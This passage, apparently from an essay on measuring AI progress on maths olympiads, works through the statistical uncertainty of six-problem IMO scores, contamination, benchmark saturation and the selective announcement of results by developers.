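Suitable pairs of models already exist for AIME. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 has a training cutoff of October 2023 and scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME. Its successor, R1-0528, has a cutoff of July 2024 and scored 89.2%. The 2024 contest fell between the two cutoffs. But a stated cutoff may not cover the later stages of training, when developers often use competition problems, so DeepSeek-R1 could have been trained on the 2024 paper and R1-0528 on the 2025 one. Both models came out before the 2026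 AIME, so that paper is the safest for measuring the difference between them.

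## How much can one paper of six problems show?

A score on a six-problem paper depends partly on luck, even if an analyst knows exactly how hard the paper was and that it was new to every system. A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different set of six problems might have suited it better or worse. The standard error of 0.8 points calculated earlier for Google's converted score covered only the luck of which contestants took part, and the luck in the system's own score is several times larger.

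### Five out of six

Suppose that the six problems are a random sample of the problems an IMO jury might set. If a system solves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n}}.$$

For five problems solved out of six, the standard error is 0.152, or 6.4 points on a 42-point paper. For the four problems that Google's systems solved in 2024, it is 8.1 points. The seven-point rise between the two years then has a standard error of $\sqrt{6.4^2 + 8.1^2} \approx 10.3$ points, which is more than the rise itself, even before any correction for an easier paper.

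Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every test score. This is good advice for tests with thousands of questions, but the simple formula is unreliable with six. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the interval for five out of six is 54% to 113%, which is impossible. For six out of six the standard error is zero, which would mean that the system could never fail. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and six results are too few for this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

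The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains every success rate $p$ for which the observed share would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from $p$ instead of from the observed share:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Problems solved | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 29% to 104% | 30% to 90% |
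| 5 of 6 | 54% to 113% | 44% to 97% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% |

A success rate of 75% lies inside all three Wilson intervals, so the three totals alone don't rule out that the results of 2024, 2025 and 2026 came from equally good systems. That is implausible, however, because many other systems also did well in 2026.

These intervals are probably a little too wide, since the jury picks a mix of easy and hard problems instead of a random sample, and a strong system is almost certain to solve the easy ones. The imaginary paper A from the section on item response theory allows for this by giving each problem its own difficulty. The total of a solver of ability 1.5 on that paper has a standard deviation of

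$$\sqrt{\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)} \approx 0.96 \text{ problems},$$

or 6.7 points. Six problems with the same average chance of success, 56% each, would give 8.5 points. Luck is still worth about one whole problem.

### The same solver on papers A and B

The solver of ability 1.5 averages 3.3 problems on paper A and 4.3 on paper B, whose only really hard problem is the last. Its chance of solving at least five is the chance of solving all six plus the chances of the six ways to miss exactly one:

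$$P(\text{at least 5}) = \prod_j P_j + \sum_k (1 - P_k)\prod_{j \ne k} P_j.$$

This comes to $0.009 + 0.095 \approx 10\%$ on paper A and $0.013 + 0.428 \approx 44\%$ on paper B.

| Problems solved | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 39% | 14% |
| 4 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 9% | 43% |
| 6 | 1% | 1% |

The average differs by less than one problem, but the chance of reaching five is more than four times as high on paper B. A fixed milestone such as "five problems solved" can therefore exaggerate a modest difference in difficulty. If the solver sat paper A one year and paper B the next without changing, it would appear to improve 65% of the time, stay level 23% and get worse 12%.

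### More attempts or more problems?

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers when it attempts the same question again. Data noise comes from testing the model on one set of questions instead of another equally good set. More attempts at each question reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

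Miller gives the formula. Let $x_i$ be a model's chance of solving problem $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its result on that problem from one attempt to the next. With $n$ problems and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's example, a model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so $\operatorname{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\operatorname{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$. On a six-problem paper, the standard error is 8.6 points with one attempt at each problem and 6.1 with four, and it would still be 4.9 with unlimited attempts.

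The formula also shows that a fixed number of attempts gives a smaller standard error when spread over more papers. With sixty attempts, the standard error is equivalent to 2.7 points on a 42-point paper if they are spread over ten papers, one at each problem, and 5.4 points if they are all on a single paper, ten at each problem.

Many published intervals don't reflect this distinction. *MathArena* calculates the variance as $\hat p(1 - \hat p)/N$, where $N$ counts each of a model's four answers to a problem separately. With 30 problems, $N = 120$, which gives the 8.9-point margin mentioned earlier for a model that scores 50%. This margin is wide enough for the prediction noise, but the formula also divides the data noise by four, as if the model had attempted 120 different problems.

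The correction depends on how similar the answers to one problem are. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same problem, the variance has to be multiplied by what survey statisticians call the design effect,

$$1 + \rho(K - 1).$$

In Miller's example $\rho$ is 1/3, so with four attempts the design effect is 2 and the margin grows from 8.9 points to 12.7. If a model always solved or always failed a given problem, $\rho$ would be 1, the margin would be 17.9 points, and the three extra attempts would add no information. In Miller's example, the margin for a difference between two years also grows, from about 13 points to 18. An excess of 10 to 20 points on the 2024 AIME is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that any one model was contaminated, but QwQ-Preview-32B's 40-point excess is still far outside the margin.

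*MathArena* tested how stable its scores were by generating 100 solutions per problem with each of four models, then dividing each model's solutions into 25 sets of four per problem. Each model's 25 scores were close together, which shows that four attempts are enough to measure a model on those particular problems. Every set used the same problems, so the test couldn't show how much the scores depended on the choice of problems.

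A better argument for small contests is that *MathArena*'s model rankings on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC (a Carnegie Mellon University contest) had correlations above 80%. One contest is usually enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it may not separate two good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini both scored 82.5% on HMMT, but on CMIMC Gemini scored 58.1% and o4-mini 84.4%.

The 2025 IMO results show what happens with only six problems. GPT-5's average marks in *MathArena*'s test were 2.3, 0, 1.8, 5.3, 6.8 and 0, for a total of 16 points. Treating its 24 answers as independent gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Using the six problem averages instead, as Miller advises, gives

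$$\sqrt{6} \times 2.8 \approx 6.9 \text{ points},$$

where 2.8 is the standard deviation of the averages. Even this may be too small. Standard errors that group answers in this way tend to come out too low when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. An IMO paper has six. *MathArena* itself advises caution when comparing models with similar IMO scores.

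Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of the noise. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.7 points on that paper. The standard error of the difference would have been about 8.7 points if they had taken separate papers, but subtracting their marks problem by problem reduces it to 5.2, partly because both models scored zero on problems 2 and 6. The lead is still well within the noise. Google's 2024 and 2025 systems took different papers, so their results can't be compared this way.

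### Testing on many past papers

The obvious remedy is to run both systems on the same large set of papers. Suppose that two systems both have about as much luck in their totals as the imaginary solver on paper A, and that each makes one attempt at every problem. Over $m$ papers, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 6.7}{\sqrt{m}} \approx \frac{9.5}{\sqrt{m}} \text{ points}.$$

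It would take eight papers for a seven-point improvement to be two standard errors above zero. Google's improvement after equating was 1.4 points, which would take about 185 papers, and there have been only 67 IMOs. If each system attempted every problem ten times, about 19 papers would be enough, provided that problems that were hard for one system were equally hard for the other.

Using many papers also reduces the effect of an unusually hard or easy year. The gold boundaries from 2020 to 2026 have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If difficulty varied independently from year to year, averaging the boundary over ten papers would reduce this to 1.2 points, so two systems tested on different sets of ten papers could still be compared fairly well.

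AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, or 84%, and the first version solved 54%. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points. The 30-point gap is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. An easier paper can't explain it either, because both versions faced the same problems. A single year's IMO has only one or two geometry problems, which is too few to show this difference.

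A large sample of old problems may still be a poor guide to new ones. Peking University reports that AlphaGeometry, which had solved 25 of 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022, solved only three of ten new problems that researchers had chosen as suitable for olympiads. Those ten were not a random sample, and they may have been harder than usual. Still, adding more past papers reduces only the random error from which problems happened to be included, not the error from any difference between the old problems and the ones we want to draw conclusions about.

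Contamination is the main practical obstacle, because a recent language model has probably seen the old papers and their solutions. Testers can write new papers in the IMO's format, but no contestants have sat them. They can also run every system on each year's IMO paper as soon as it appears, which avoids both problems but takes years to produce a large sample.

### When many systems score 42

By July 2026 the IMO was too easy for its scores to distinguish between the best systems. Besides RedNote's and Huawei's systems, four scored 42 in Deedy Das's private test: those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) and Axiom Math, the start-up behind the theorem prover AxiomProver. Anthropic and Cline also published perfect scores. The quality of the marking varied greatly.

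| System | Score | Who marked the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | IMO markers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| RedNote, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 42 | Three AI models, with human experts marking one solution per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026, tested by Cline | 42 | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements |
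| Four systems tested by Das, 2026 | 42 each | No official marking |

Official marking establishes whether the proofs are correct, but not how they were produced. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the 2025 systems had used or whether people had been involved (Himalaya Times, 2025).

Results on the same paper also differed between testers. Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, even though Cline counted the model's best mark on each problem from several attempts. That seven-point gap equals Google's improvement from 2024 to 2025. Cline warns that changes to the prompt, retries and faults at the companies hosting the models can shift a score, and differences in marking may also have contributed.

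Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 more thoroughly, having it write four separate solutions to each of the six problems without tools. A solution counted only if all three AI judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then marked the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks.

If the model's average chance of solving these six problems had been below 88%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 24 attempts right. It was therefore very reliable on this paper. For IMO problems in general, the same reasoning supports a lower limit of only 61%, because a system might always solve the problems it can do and always fail the others, so that four attempts at a problem give no more information than one.

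A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. The table gives the chance of a perfect score on the imaginary paper A under the Rasch model.

| Ability | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

A higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable, so the ability estimate for a system with a perfect score is infinite. The analyst can say only that the ability is probably above about 2.25. A system of ability 4 and one of ability 10 could both score 42, and the paper would not distinguish them.

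Time and cost can still distinguish systems that solve every problem. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American university contest, but only eight within the exam time. Eight is the better figure for comparing it with students, and it leaves room for a later system to improve. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score for $3.23, while Claude Fable 5 got 41 points for $17.20. However, a cheaper solution doesn't show that a system could solve harder problems.

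To measure that, testers need harder problems. *MathArena* predicted in 2025 that contests with numerical answers might be saturated as early as 2026, with the best models solving nearly every problem. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired all of the platform's competition tests, including the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, because of saturation and concerns about contamination.

In ArXivLean, one of the replacements, models have to prove new research results in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8% on the September 2026 edition and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%, so both have plenty of room to improve. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that a future version could use open problems, where any solution would be a new mathematical result. But people don't sit these tests, so there are no medal boundaries or percentile ranks to compare the models with.

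### Announcing only the good years

The calculations so far assume that every result is published, but developers don't have to publish theirs. According to Himalaya Times, the IMO said companies had "privately tested" their models on the 2025 problems, and the public can't tell how many of those tests went badly.

Suppose that half of all years have a paper like A and half have one like B, and that a developer announces a result only if its system solves at least five problems. If the system is the imaginary solver and never improves, the share of announcements that come from years with a paper like B is

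$$\frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.10} \approx 81\%.$$

The developer would therefore announce milestones mostly in years with favourable papers, even without intending to mislead anyone. It would have a 72% chance of making at least one such announcement in four years. In the year after an announcement, the system would solve 3.8 problems on average, but the developer would usually not publicise that result. Anyone who saw only the announcements would think the system reliably solved five.

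Competition between developers strengthens the effect. If five developers each had a system as good as the imaginary solver, and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one would solve five problems is 42% on paper A and 95% on paper B. The first AI gold medal was therefore likely to come on a paper that suited AI. The 2025 paper, with its unusually easy problem 3, is consistent with this, but one case can't show that selective announcement was the cause. Google also announced its 2024 result, even though it fell just short of gold.

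Selection within a single paper can have an even larger effect. If the imaginary solver attempts each problem on paper A ten times and the tester reports the best mark on each, its chance of solving at least five rises from 10% to 98%. Cline discloses that its scores come from this kind of selection.

When a system chooses among its own drafts before anyone marks them, the selection is part of what it can do, because it has to recognise the better proofs without seeing any marks. A tester who picks the best attempt after marking uses information that the system didn't have. In *MathArena*'s 2025 IMO test, the models chose from 32 drafts per proof, and a judge who looked at some of the drafts estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

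Developers could remove most of the doubt by announcing in advance which system they will enter and how many attempts it will make, and by agreeing to publish the result whatever it is. The 2026 IMO already gave AI entrants a deadline for their solutions. If the organisers also published every entrant's score, outsiders could see how many systems had failed. They would still not know about private tests by companies that never entered.
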